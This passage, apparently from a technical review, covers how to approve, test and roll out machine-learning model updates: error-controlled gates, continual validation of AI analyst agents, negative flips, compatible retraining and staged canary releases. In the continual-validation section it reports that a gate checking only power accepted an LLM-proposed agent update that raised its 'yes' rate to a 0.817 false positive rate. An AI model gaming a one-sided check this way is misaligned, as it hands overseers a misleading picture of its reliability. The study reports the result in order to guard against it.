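Reset lost about seven points on both measures in the first simulation because each small trade-off looked acceptable compared with the previous one. Baseline did badly in the second because the first model was weak and almost any later one could beat it, so Baseline kept approving candidates as they got worse. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

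Their caution delayed improvement when the candidates were good. In a simulation where every candidate was four points better than the current model on both measures, all the updating policies ended with a sensitivity of about 80%. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% for BAC, 77.1% for Reset and 79.0% for approving everything. Feng and colleagues note that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and that an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

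### Continual validation

Simulated test data never run out, which removes the need to reuse a holdout. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use this for AI agents that analyse studies and make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a new product feature increases sales. These researchers, who also worked on REUSE, want to limit the false positive rate, the probability that an agent says "yes" when the true answer is "no". They call their method continual validation. For update number $r$, it works as follows:

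1. The validator freezes the proposed version of the agent. If this version uses a new kind of input, the validator adds test scenarios that cover it.
2. It simulates new data sets for every scenario, all with "no" as the correct answer.
3. It runs the new version and a standard statistical analysis on the same data sets, and counts the false positives.
4. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the new version's false positive rate in each scenario, with an error allowance of $\delta_r = 6(\delta - \delta_0)/(\pi^2 r^2)$.
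5. It deploys the new version only if the bound is at most $\alpha'$ in every scenario. Otherwise the current version stays in service. Either way, the developer learns the result and can use it to design the next update.

Here $\delta$ is the lifetime risk of ever deploying a version whose false positive rate is above $\alpha'$ in a tested scenario, and $\delta_0$ is a small part of it reserved for errors in checking the standard analysis. The level $\alpha'$ is slightly stricter than the real target, $\alpha$:

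$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \delta}{1 - \delta}$$

The error limit $\alpha'$ is set below the target $\alpha$ to allow for the worst case, in which a bad version gets through and is wrong every time. A bad version gets through with probability at most $\delta$, and otherwise the error rate is at most $\alpha'$, so $\alpha'$ is chosen to satisfy $\delta + (1 - \delta)\alpha' = \alpha$. With a target of 5% and a lifetime risk $\delta$ of 0.5%, $\alpha'$ is 4.52%. The guarantee holds for any number of updates, even if the agent designs them in response to earlier rejections.

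Sun and colleagues tried the method on two agents. One decided whether two versions of a drug deliver the same amount of the active substance to the body. The other analysed A/B tests of a shopping app. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposed an update meant to increase the agent's power, its probability of correctly outputting "yes". They ran the ten rounds 20 times for each gate. The table shows the share of runs in which the gate deployed at least one version with a false positive rate above 5%.

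| Gate | Drug studies | A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| Test for higher power | 100% | 95% |
| Same simulated benchmark every time | 20% | 0% |
| One-time choice from a preset list | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Continual validation kept false positive rates at or below 0.045 in the drug studies and 0.044 in the A/B tests, compared with rates of up to 0.098 and 0.183 without any validation. The agents still improved, reaching 82% and 96% of the power a developer could have achieved by knowing every version's true error rate. The preset list was equally safe but reached only 52% and 80%, because it could not include decision rules that the language model invented later.

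The test for higher power was the most harmful. In the A/B tests, it accepted a version with a false positive rate of 0.817. An agent can always increase its power by outputting "yes" more often, so a gate that measures only power favours agents that do this. Similarly, a fraud gate that counted only the frauds caught would favour a model that blocked everybody.

Continual validation depends on realistic simulations. In the drug studies, the deployed versions had false positive rates at or below 5% in at least 666 of 690 scenarios that the validation had not included. The worst rate was 5.8%, in cases where volunteers' responses affected whether they dropped out. Statisticians have studied drug trials for decades and can simulate most of what goes wrong in them, whereas a fraud team can simulate only the tricks that thieves have already tried.

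### When a gate stops all learning

Ma and Wu (2026) argue in *When Validation Stops Learning* that researchers should count the good updates a gate blocks as well as the bad ones it lets through, because a gate that rejects everything never installs a worse model. Their example is a robot that learns one task after another. Each update must raise the robot's success rate on the new task by at least five percentage points and may not lower it on any old task by more than five.

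The first update involves three comparisons, one for the new task and two for old ones. The total risk $\delta$ is 5%, so the first update's allowance is $\alpha_1 = 6 \times 0.05/\pi^2 = 0.0304$. In each test pair, the old and new policies attempt the same task from the same starting position. The result is +1 if only the new policy succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail.

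Suppose the update leaves the robot's behaviour on an old task completely unchanged, so every pair gives 0. One standard rule, based on Hoeffding's inequality, puts a margin of error around the average result of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m/\alpha_t)}{n}}$$

where $m$ is the number of comparisons and $n$ is the number of pairs in each. The update can pass only if this margin is at most 0.05. With $m = 3$, that requires

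$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(6/0.0304)}{0.05^2} \approx 4{,}228.1$$

or 4,229 pairs. Three comparisons with two attempts per pair make 25,374 attempts, all to confirm that nothing has changed. The number is so large because the rule uses only the range of possible results, from −1 to +1. It makes no use of the fact that every observed result was 0.

The other rule counts the wins and losses separately. If the new policy really did lose 5% of pairs, the probability of seeing no losses in $n$ pairs would be $0.95^n$. The rule divides the allowance among four bounds for each of the three comparisons, so each gets $0.0304/12 = 0.00253$. The old task therefore passes when

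$$0.95^n \le 0.00253, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.00253}{\ln 0.95} \approx 116.6$$

or 117 pairs. Both rules are valid and give the same guarantee, but the second needs 36 times less data when the policies rarely disagree.

Ma and Wu compared the rules in a simple simulator in which a robot pushes objects that vary in how easily they move. They applied both rules to the same 256 updates and allowed up to 2,000 attempts to test each one. The rule based on wins and losses accepted 81 updates (31.6%), all of them good, while the Hoeffding rule accepted none. With a limit of 20,000 attempts, the win-loss rule accepted 229 and the Hoeffding rule still accepted none.

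In a second experiment, each gate's decisions affected what the robot learned next. After eight updates, the robot with the better gate succeeded on 59.6% of attempts across all ten tasks, compared with 31.4% for one that never updated. But a robot that mixed old examples into its training and accepted every update reached 100%, with no forgetting. Some of its updates broke the rules only because they improved a task by less than five points.

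The gate did much worse because its budget of 2,000 attempts became too small. At the first update, 2,000 attempts provide 333 pairs for each comparison, and 117 are enough. By the fourth, the robot has more tasks to protect and the error allowance is smaller. The same 2,000 attempts then provide only 166 pairs per comparison, while the rule needs at least 185. No update after the third could pass, which in effect stopped the robot from learning. This capped the acceptance rate at three of eight updates, or 37.5%, and the gate accepted 37.1%.

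This simulator favoured ungated replay because the task has only one step and at least one candidate in each round left old behaviour unchanged by design. Training on new examples alone, also without a gate, left the robot with a final success rate of 28.1%, worse than never updating. An operator can't know in advance which of these situations a pipeline is in, so some gate is still worth having. But the operator should work out before deployment how many updates the testing budget can support, and get more test data or a person's review before reaching that limit.

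Rejecting a candidate also costs more when conditions are changing. The gift card gang costs the bank €10,000 a day for as long as the old model stays in service, so keeping that model is not automatically the cautious choice.

### What a passed test does not cover

All of these guarantees apply to data like those in the test. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods of online error control require the data distribution to stay the same. Feng and colleagues simulated a changing distribution, using candidates that were worse than the current model on average but better at certain times. BAC approved some of them at those times. Its average sensitivity over the run was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

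Using only recent data helps, but it can't reveal future changes. In Balachandran's tests with sudden bursts of drift, the method's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference at some point in 15.6% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the failures to 6.5% of the restarted periods.

A gate also doesn't check tasks outside the test. Ma and Wu's guarantee covers only the old tasks on the protected list, and every task added to that list makes the next update harder to approve. Even on tested tasks, the average can improve while results get worse for particular customers.

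Late labels make both problems worse. A test on day 100 can use payments only up to day 70, the day before the gang began, so it can't measure how many of the gang's frauds the candidate catches.

By day 110 the team can train on the gang's first ten days, but that leaves no later labelled payments for testing. Holding out a random part of those ten days would show whether the model had learned the trick, but not whether the model would still work on later payments. Waiting one more day would cost €10,000 and provide about 100 newer gang frauds, plenty for a clear result. Waiting a full week would cost €70,000 and allow a more thorough test on the other kinds of fraud. Even then, the team could find out how the model handles current payments only by using it live.

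## Updates that improve the average and break particular cases

A candidate can win a fair test and still fail on cases that the incumbent handled correctly. Researchers call each of these cases a negative flip. A positive flip goes the other way, from wrong to right. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 10,000 test cases:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 8,700 | 300 |
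| Incumbent wrong | 500 | 500 |

The candidate is right in 500 of the 800 cases where it and the current model disagree, far more than chance would explain, so it would easily pass a paired test. But it is wrong in the other 300, which the current model gets right, so the update makes the model worse for anyone who relied on those cases.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all $N$ test cases that flip from right to wrong:

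$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\right)$$

In the example, the rate is 3%. Some researchers divide by the number of the incumbent's correct answers instead, which gives 3.3%, so published rates are not always comparable. The rate also can't exceed the candidate's error rate, which makes accurate models look good. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the rate by the candidate's error rate. This gives 37.5% in the example, so the incumbent would have avoided more than a third of the candidate's errors.

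Flips occur even when nothing important has changed. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. A pipeline that retrains such a network from scratch every week could get different images wrong each week without becoming more accurate.

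### People who have learned when to trust a model

People who work with a model gradually learn where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may follow its advice.

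The researchers tested the idea with an online game in which paid workers classified 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the game compute the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer also earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning the pattern in Marvin's errors, for example that it was always wrong about blue squares.

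Halfway through the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the new version made errors only on the same kinds of objects as before, or on a subset of them, such as small blue squares. These workers' performance improved. For others, the new version also made errors on objects that the old one had got right. They did worse than workers who received no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

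Under these payoffs, a worker who knows the old pattern perfectly earns an average of $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ cents per object. If the new version fails on 5% of objects, all of them ones on which the worker has learned to trust the model, average earnings fall to $0.75 \times 4 - 0.05 \times 16 = 2.2$ cents until the worker notices.

Performance stabilised again later in the game, so much of the harm came from relearning. A pipeline that updates every week might not leave people enough time to relearn. However, the workers had no expertise of their own to rely on, because the game assigned the correct answers at random. A doctor who can examine the patient may catch some of the new errors.

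Different people rely on a model for different cases. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adapted the training objective to individual users. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users.

### Software built around the old model

Other software can depend on a model just as closely. According to Yan and colleagues, companies seldom update large image classifiers, despite the steady improvements that researchers report, because an update might break the surrounding system.

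An image search service, for example, stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each picture and compares embeddings to find matches. A new model's embeddings usually can't be compared with the stored ones, so the service has to reprocess its whole collection. Backward-compatible training avoids this by using the old model as a reference while training the new one, as described in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026). The method in *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) instead adds a small adapter that takes one to two hours to train on eight GPUs. But comparable embeddings don't guarantee the same answers. In Yan and colleagues' tests, an established form of backward-compatible training left the negative flip rate almost unchanged, at 6.39% compared with 6.44%.

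Companies also tune their prompts to a particular language model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) ran two fixed prompts on successive versions of four model families to grade how relevant passages were to search queries. With the simpler prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% on one data set. Across both data sets, the negative flip rate was 28.0%. The paper describes this as a share of the old model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures are consistent only with a share of all grades, in which case the new model got almost half of the old model's correct grades wrong. The rate was 2.3% for the much smaller step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

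The other prompt made the model grade each passage against a list of questions. With this prompt, the same GPT update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%, but 11.5% of grades still flipped from right to wrong. A model provider therefore can't test an update on behalf of all its customers, because the same update may help one product and damage another.

### Training the candidate to agree with the incumbent

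The simplest remedy, which Bansal and colleagues proposed, is to penalize the candidate more for errors on training examples that the incumbent got right. On data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, up to a point. The method was less reliable for image recognition, where Yan and colleagues found that it reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 5.72% on one collection of photographs but raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on another.

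Their own method, focal distillation, trains the candidate to imitate the incumbent's outputs, with extra weight on the examples that the incumbent got right:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\sum_i \left[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)\right] D_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $D_i$ is the distance between the two models' outputs on example $i$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, agreement counts six times as much where the incumbent was right. When the researchers retrained the same network on the same data, the method prevented 409 negative flips per 10,000 images but added 18 errors overall.

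Yan and colleagues also tried ensembles, averaging the outputs of 16 networks for the old model and 16 for the new one. Averaging partly cancels the random differences between networks, so two ensembles disagree less often than two single networks. This gave the lowest flip rate and improved accuracy, but each prediction takes 16 times as much computing, and the old model must already be an ensemble.

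Updates that add new categories cause more flips, because the new categories narrow the margin by which the model recognises the old ones. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) add a bonus to the new categories' scores during training, so the network has to learn to recognise the old ones by a wider margin. They remove the bonus when the model goes into use. To protect accuracy on the new categories, the network is also trained to imitate a second model that learned all the categories in the usual way.

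The table shows the results on ImageNet, with each figure before the arrow coming from an update without the remedy.

| Remedy | Update | Negative flip rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Same network, retrained | 6.44% → 2.35% | 30.29% → 30.47% |
| Focal distillation | Larger network | 4.89% → 2.92% | 25.85% → 26.53% |
| Focal distillation | Larger network, more data | 3.56% → 2.44% | 23.81% → 27.90% |
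| Ensembles of 16 | Same network, retrained | 6.44% → 1.70% | 30.29% → 25.98% |
| Margin preserving training | More categories | 9.15% → 6.09% | 32.88% → 32.76% |

Focal distillation sacrifices more accuracy when the candidate would otherwise have been much better than the incumbent. It is worthwhile only if a negative flip is sufficiently more harmful than any other error. The flip must be 4% more harmful for the retrained network, 35% more harmful for the larger network, and almost five times as harmful for the larger network with more data.

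### Compatible updates for language models

Many companies adapt a language model to their own task with an adapter, and they have to train a new one when the base model changes. *ReLoRA* (2026) notes that these companies currently bear the full cost of retraining. The new adapter also causes flips, even if the company trains it exactly as it trained the old one.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a project at Apple, proposes an extra round of training for the new adapter. For each token in a training answer, the method pulls the adapter's prediction towards the new model's if the adapter currently predicts the token correctly, and towards the old model's if it doesn't.

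MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally good. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy, but 10.3% of answers flipped from right to wrong. MUSCLE cut this to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, perhaps by combining knowledge from the two versions. It did little for updates that brought large improvements. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, it slightly increased these flips on HellaSwag, from 3.1% to 3.3%. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 30.0% to 27.0% and hardly changed the flips.

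Echterhoff and colleagues did not test updates that change the model's vocabulary. Such updates are a serious obstacle because the method compares predictions token by token. According to *Heirloom* (2026), the upgrade from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 enlarged the vocabulary by 63% and replaced three of every four attention layers with a different type.

An operator could also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with 10% of requests in three cases. Only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three more solved. In the other two, avoiding negative flips did not clearly outweigh losing correct answers from the new model.

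It is hard to know which requests to send back. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's low confidence was a good sign of a flip. The new model was less confident on a randomly chosen flip than on a randomly chosen non-flip 82% to 85% of the time. But in production nobody knows which questions the old model would get right, and across all questions the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

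### Checking subgroups

Flips do the most damage when they are concentrated in one group of people. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 cases in the first example come from customers of the foreign bank, and the incumbent was right about 450 of them. If 100 of the 300 negative flips and only ten of the positive ones affect this group, its accuracy falls from 90% to 72%. Accuracy for everyone else rises to 93%, and overall accuracy is still 92%.

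Retraining can cause this kind of harm while fixing another problem. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a health insurance model whose performance had declined for one subgroup. Retraining it on new data and using the new version for everyone helped that subgroup but made predictions worse for another. When the researchers used the new version only for the first subgroup, it did about as well there, and everyone else's predictions stayed the same. The fraud team could use a new model only for small online gift card purchases, but it would first have to identify them as the problem.

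Adding data does not reliably protect the worst-off group either. In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), performance on that group varied widely depending on which data sources the researchers combined.

A gate can test each group separately, but small groups rarely provide enough evidence. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, simulated a test for a fairness gap of 0.05 between two groups. The test detected the gap 9% of the time with 500 patients in each group, 73% of the time with 8,000, and 88% of the time with 12,000. The median group in the study's benchmark had 308 patients, and one group, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

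A paired test, which compares the candidate and the incumbent on the same cases, requires fewer cases. Suppose that 7.5% of the frauds in one group are caught only by the incumbent and 2.5% only by the candidate. A test at the 5% level needs about 245 frauds to have an 80% chance of detecting the net loss. If the group makes 1,000 payments a day and two of them are fraudulent, collecting 245 frauds takes four months.

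The number of groups also grows quickly when a team combines characteristics such as age, sex and region, as *meval* (2025) points out. If a gate tests 20 groups independently at the 5% level and blocks the update when any test fails, it will block a harmless update 64% of the time. Making each test stricter to limit the overall chance of a false alarm fixes this but requires even more data from each group.

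Standard tests can also have error rates that differ from their stated ones. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), they were badly calibrated for very small groups and became more reliable at around 200 cases. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits a statistical model across the groups instead of analysing each one alone, and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases. But an estimate that uses data from other groups could miss a problem that affects only one. For a group of 30 patients, a person can read through every negative flip.

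### Copying the incumbent's mistakes

A candidate that learns to agree with the incumbent may also learn its mistakes. Focal distillation reduces this risk by giving more weight to the incumbent's correct answers, but it doesn't remove it. When Yan and colleagues trained the candidate to imitate only the correct answers, the negative flip rate was 5.25%, much worse than the 2.35% they got by including the wrong ones at a lower weight. They explain that the candidate has to be trained on all of the incumbent's behaviour to learn it properly.

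Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that imitating the old model worked less well than simply penalizing new errors. Their old models had been trained on only 200 examples, whereas Yan and colleagues' had been trained on a large data set. This suggests that imitation helps only when the old model is already good.

MUSCLE is designed to preserve some of the old model's mistakes. If the new adapter gets a token wrong, training pulls it towards the old model even if the old model was wrong too. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users may have found ways to cope with familiar errors, so a new wrong answer can be worse than the old one. They also warn that the method could pass on the old model's biases, but did not test whether it does.

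Giving extra weight to the incumbent's correct answers doesn't help when those answers are out of date, as with the small gift card purchases from before the gang arrived. The team should judge the incumbent on current labels and leave the outdated purchases out of the agreement term.

A gate that limits negative flips needs similar care. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that restricts the negative flip rate to zero or a small constant. If a candidate stops the gang by flagging every small gift card purchase, each genuine one becomes a negative flip. A limit of zero would block this update, and the gang's frauds would continue. A person therefore has to decide how many wrongly flagged purchases to accept for each fraud caught, and the gate can then apply that limit automatically. The gate should also compare the candidate with versions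 older than the current one, because a case that the last update broke doesn't count as a flip if the candidate also gets it wrong.

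## Releasing an update in stages and reversing it

A staged release tests a candidate on live traffic while limiting the damage it can do. The candidate first runs without affecting users, then answers a small share of requests, and finally answers all of them, while the operator keeps the old model ready to restore. The stages delay good updates as well as bad ones, and when labels arrive late, that delay can do more harm than the errors it prevents.

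### Shadow running, canary release and full release

In shadow running, both models receive the same live requests, but only the incumbent's answers take effect. The candidate's answers don't affect customers, so the fraud team could run it on all million payments a day. Engineers would notice a crash or slow responses within minutes. Within a day they would know whether the candidate would have blocked about 2,500 payments, as the incumbent does, or 50,000. A month later, they could use the labels to see which model had done better on the payments the incumbent approved. But shadow running can't show how the payments the incumbent blocked would have turned out, or how customers and thieves would respond to the candidate's decisions.

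A canary release uses the candidate model to make real decisions for a small share of traffic. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on the experience of Google engineers, points out that this approach makes rollback very fast because the old model is still running.

Suppose the incumbent catches 75% of frauds and a new candidate catches only 65%. A 1% canary sends the candidate 10,000 payments a day, including 20 frauds, so the bank misses two more frauds a day and loses an extra €200. After a full release, it would lose an extra €20,000 a day. In a week of the canary, the candidate would miss about 49 of 140 frauds instead of 35, which is enough for the team to notice. But the last labels for that week arrive 30 days later. If the canary runs for all 37 days, the extra losses come to €7,400, compared with €740,000 for a full release.

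The same caution is expensive when the candidate is good. If the candidate would have stopped the gift card gang, holding it at 1% of traffic for 37 days costs the bank about €366,000.

In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood give two further reasons why canaries work less well for models than for ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends heavily on what users are doing at the time, so collecting solid evidence can take longer than the release schedule allows. Companies also often run several models at once, and these can influence each other, which leaves no stable baseline for comparison.

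A full release exposes everybody to the candidate and is the first real test of how it handles the whole load. It is also the first real test of how the candidate's decisions affect the systems and people around it, such as the staff who review suspicious payments. Rare faults also occur more often. A fault that affects one payment in 100,000 would occur about once in ten days under the 1% canary and ten times a day after full release.

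A rollback stops new errors by the candidate, but exposes everybody again to those of the old model.

### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback design

Sadeghian and colleagues turned these stages into automatic rules called Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR) and tested whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. A RAR system is always in one of five states: normal service, a canary on part of the traffic, a canary on all of it, or one of two holds that follow a rollback.

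The system retrains only if it is in normal service and three conditions hold:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. Labels have arrived for at least 70% of the training window. This window covers 2,700 cases and starts at the estimated beginning of the drift, so the candidate learns only from cases after the change.
3. The incumbent's accuracy has fallen at least five percentage points below its level before the drift.

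If there is an alarm but either of the other conditions is not met, the system alerts a person, keeps the current model in service and increases monitoring for a while. It can still retrain later, for example when enough labels have arrived.

A new candidate first receives 20% of the traffic until the system has labels for 300 of its cases. It then receives all the traffic for another 600 labelled cases, while the incumbent runs in shadow for comparison. The system rolls back if the candidate's accuracy is more than three percentage points below the incumbent's, if it does worse than always predicting the most common class, or if the inputs look corrupted for a sustained period.

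A candidate that survives both canaries still has to win enough of the cases on which the two models disagree:

$$z = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{\sqrt{n_+ + n_-}} \ge 1$$

where $n_+$ counts the cases that only the candidate got right and $n_-$ those that only the incumbent got right. If the models disagree on 60 of the 600 cases, the candidate needs at least 34 wins. An equally good candidate would reach that by luck about 18% of the time, so this is a much weaker test than the usual 5% level.

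The system can run some checks before labels arrive. It examines the inputs as they come in, and it stops a canary if the candidate starts giving the same answer to every case while the incumbent's answers vary and the two models disagree strongly. Disagreement alone would be a bad reason to stop, because after a real change, a candidate that has learned the new rule should disagree with the outdated incumbent.

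After a rollback, the system pauses retraining for a period that depends on the cause. If the data were corrupted, it bars all retraining until it has seen 200 clean cases in a row or 5,000 cases have passed. If the candidate was simply poor, retraining stops for 1,500 cases. This second pause can end early if accuracy has fallen very far (15 points by default), the inputs are clean and enough labels are available. A single long pause for both causes would stop the system from retraining repeatedly on corrupted data, but could also prevent it from responding to a real change soon after the fault had cleared.

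### How long a staged update takes

Sadeghian and colleagues estimate the length of one complete update, counted in cases from the start of the drift, as

$$L \approx \max\left(L_D,\ \tau + \theta_L W_{\text{train}}\right) + \left(\tau + \frac{W_1}{p_1}\right) + \left(\tau + W_2\right)$$

Here $L_D$ is the time the detector takes to raise an alarm, and $\tau$ is the label delay, 800 cases by default. $W_{\text{train}}$ is the training window and $\theta_L$ the share of it that needs labels. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the numbers of labelled cases the two canaries require, and $p_1$ is the share of traffic sent to the smaller canary.

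Gathering the training labels takes $800 + 0.7 \times 2{,}700 = 2{,}690$ cases. The 20% canary takes $800 + 300/0.2 = 2{,}300$ cases and the full-traffic canary takes $800 + 600 = 1{,}400$, or 3,700 in total. If the detector raises its alarm within the first 2,690 cases, the whole update takes 6,390 cases. If the data change again before then, the system will not have finished adapting to the previous change.

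The 30-day label delay appears three times in the formula, so an update to the fraud model takes at least 90 days, however much traffic the bank has. In the gift card example, the team retrains on day 110 and the candidate enters service on day 111. Under RAR's rules, it would handle 20% of payments until at least day 141, when the first labels for its decisions arrive. Over the 20 days until the gang stops on day 130, the candidate would save the bank €40,000, which is less than the €50,000 that retraining cost. It would save €200,000 if it handled all payments.

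### What happened in the tests

RAR did worse than simpler policies in some cases, although the researchers had expected it to match or beat them everywhere. They tested it on eight real data streams and five built from real streams with artificial changes or corruption. They compared it with six other policies: never retraining, retraining every 2,700 cases, retraining after every ADWIN alarm and releasing the result immediately, retraining after every ADWIN alarm but releasing the result through a two-stage canary, sending alerts without retraining, and retraining after an alarm only when the estimated gain exceeded the cost. All the policies used the same kind of decision tree.

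Each policy's score, its net utility, was

$$U = \text{correct predictions} - C_r\left(N_r + 0.05\,N_a + 0.2\,N_b\right)$$

where $C_r$ is the cost of one retraining, measured in wrong predictions, and $N_r$, $N_a$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks. At the reference cost, $C_r = 1$, retraining costs no more than a single error. The table converts some of the results at that cost into percentages of all predictions in the stream.

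| Data stream | Never retrain | Retrain every 2,700 cases | Retrain after each alarm | RAR | RAR without canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 71.6% | 73.2% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 75.6% |
| Flight delays | 53.7% | 60.2% | 61.4% | 56.0% | 59.4% |
| Forest cover | 40.8% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| Insect sensors, abrupt change | 48.3% | 54.6% | 52.6% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Insect sensors, gradual change | 40.2% | 57.9% | 51.0% | 44.9% | 55.3% |

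At this cost, either scheduled or alarm-triggered retraining had the highest average score among the original policies on every stream except poker hands, where there was a tie. Nothing changed in that stream, so doing nothing was the best response.

Removing the canaries raised RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams, by between 0.9 and 10.4 percentage points. It lowered the score on one stream and made no difference on the poker-hand stream. Because RAR rolls back only during a canary, this change also removed rollback. On four streams, RAR without canaries scored higher than all six other policies, which suggests that its conditions for retraining were sometimes useful and that the canaries were the part that lowered its score. Adding canaries to alarm-triggered retraining also lowered the score on 11 streams. The canaries rejected up to 57 candidates in a single run, many of which would have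 improved the predictions.

A canary can lead to a bad decision even when it measures its sample accurately, because a few hundred cases may not resemble the next 10,000. On electricity prices, RAR's final score varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the only change was which cases the router sent to the candidate.

RAR did better when the cost of retraining was high. On four streams, it beat all three alternatives (never retraining, scheduled retraining and alarm-triggered retraining) over a range of costs. On electricity prices with an artificial abrupt change, for example, the range was 237 to 961 errors per retraining. These ranges are a misleading guide for the fraud team, even though its cost of €50,000 equals 500 missed frauds and falls inside all four. A system that retrains every 2,700 cases needs an accuracy gain of 18.5 percentage points to recover a cost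 of 500 errors, while the bank, with a million payments a day, needs a gain of only 0.05 points for one day.

Before the artificial changes began, RAR also retrained only an eighth to a third as often as the alarm-triggered policy. Its lower score on most of those streams shows that avoiding unnecessary retraining has little benefit when retraining has almost no downside.

RAR finished 4.8 percentage points behind alarm-triggered retraining in a test with corrupted data, where it was expected to do well. The researchers changed the units of some flight data and deleted some values, a fault similar to the switch from euros to cents. They made the corruption subtle enough to get past the input checks, which caught only 0.5% of it. The canaries rejected candidates after the fault began in 22 of 30 runs. But RAR trains as soon as 70% of its window has labels, so its candidates had fewer examples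 to learn from. Using only recent cases also brought no benefit, because the true relation between inputs and answers had not changed.

The separate holds made no difference to the score in the planned test, because the system was not in a hold when the real change arrived. The researchers then built a stream in which corruption ended 500 cases before a real change. RAR's hold ended 146 cases before the change in every run, but a fixed waiting period of 5,000 cases was still blocking retraining when the change arrived. Accuracy was 67.0% with RAR's holds and 62.5% with the fixed period. This shows that a fixed period can delay needed retraining and lower accuracy, but not how often that happens, because the stream was designed to cause it.

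Twelve of the 13 streams come from only five original data sets. Replacing the decision tree with another type of model also reversed one of RAR's wins over alarm-triggered retraining. The unfavourable result for canaries is more consistent across streams, though the researchers did not run their planned test of how each candidate would have performed without a canary.

A more basic limitation of the net utility score for safety is that it counts every error equally. A missed €5 fraud counts as much as a missed €50,000 one, and in a hospital a needless test would count as much as a preventable death. The score also doesn't show whether errors are spread over a year or all fall on one group of customers in an hour. The study did record the largest temporary fall in accuracy, and adding canaries to alarm-triggered retraining reduced it on only six streams. But every candidate in the simulation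 was a working decision tree, and none crashed, loaded the wrong file or failed to read its inputs, which are the faults a canary detects fastest.

### What breaks in a real pipeline

Such faults are common. In *How ML Breaks* (2020), Papasian and Underwood examined outages over almost 15 years in one of Google's largest and oldest continuously running machine-learning pipelines. They found that most of the outages had little to do with machine learning and more to do with running a system spread across many computers.

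Huyen (2022) reports in *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* that 60 of the 96 failures were not directly related to machine learning. Typical causes of these 60 included scheduler errors and data pipelines that incorrectly joined records from different sources. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon (2021), a Google colleague, classed 30% of the failures as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. Huyen's totals would leave 37.5% for machine learning, so the two probably classified some failures differently. McGlohon's list of common causes begins with releases that engineers had not validated correctly.

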